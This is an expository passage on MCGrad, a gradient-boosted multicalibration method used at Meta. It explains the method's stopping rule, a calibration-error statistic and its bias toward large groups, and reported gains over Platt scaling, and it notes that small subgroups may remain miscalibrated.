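*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest application so far, a method for correcting scores that Meta uses on hundreds of models to produce over a million corrected predictions per second. Earlier methods required engineers to list the groups to protect, and took longer to run as the list grew. With MCGrad, engineers name only the features, such as age and country, and the method finds the miscalibrated groups.

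MCGrad does this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The original score is included as an additional feature, so a branch can isolate people by both group and score level, such as "under 25, in Brazil, with a score above 0.8". Correcting scores in some regions can introduce errors in others, so MCGrad repeats the process with the corrected score as the new feature. It stops when another round would increase the log loss, a measure of prediction error, on data it has set aside.

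To measure the remaining error, Tax and colleagues use a statistic from Guy and colleagues. For each group, it finds the range of scores where the total difference between predictions and outcomes is largest, divides that difference by the number of people in the group, and then divides by the expected random variation. The statistic is the largest resulting value across all groups. For a single large group with calibrated scores, it averages about 1.6.

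This statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an error, not the error's size. In a group of 10,000 people whose scores are all close to 0.5, the expected variation is 0.005, so an error of 0.01 gives a value of 2, which could easily be luck. In a group of a million such people, the same error gives 20. The statistic therefore favors large groups, as square-root weighting does, and an auditor who divided only by group size could name a different group as the worst. Tax and colleagues suggest multiplying the statistic by the expected variation to recover the size of the error.

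In live experiments, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, an older correction that fits one simple curve to everyone's scores, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7%, overall calibration for 86.0%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score ranks people, for 76.7%. At least 12% of the models therefore improved on log loss but not on ranking.

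These numbers are impressive for a fairness method in commercial use, but they describe whole populations. They do not show whether each model's worst-calibrated subgroup was better off afterward, and a measure restricted to subgroups could give different results.

They also show that the correction sometimes brings no gain. For about one model in nine, for example, log loss did not improve. MCGrad returns the original score if the first round fails to improve log loss on held-out data. One likely reason is that the original model was already good. Training boosted trees pushes the average error toward zero in every region that a tree can describe, so a model trained that way on the same features leaves little to correct.

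Another possible reason is that the group is small. Correcting a 10-point error for 1% of the population lowers the mean squared error by only 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, and the log loss also changes very little. On a modest validation set, random variation could hide such an improvement, and the method would stop with the group's scores still wrong. For the same reason, a round that helps most people could make a small group's scores worse without triggering the stop. Because the stopping rule uses average loss, an auditor who cares about small groups still has to check them separately.
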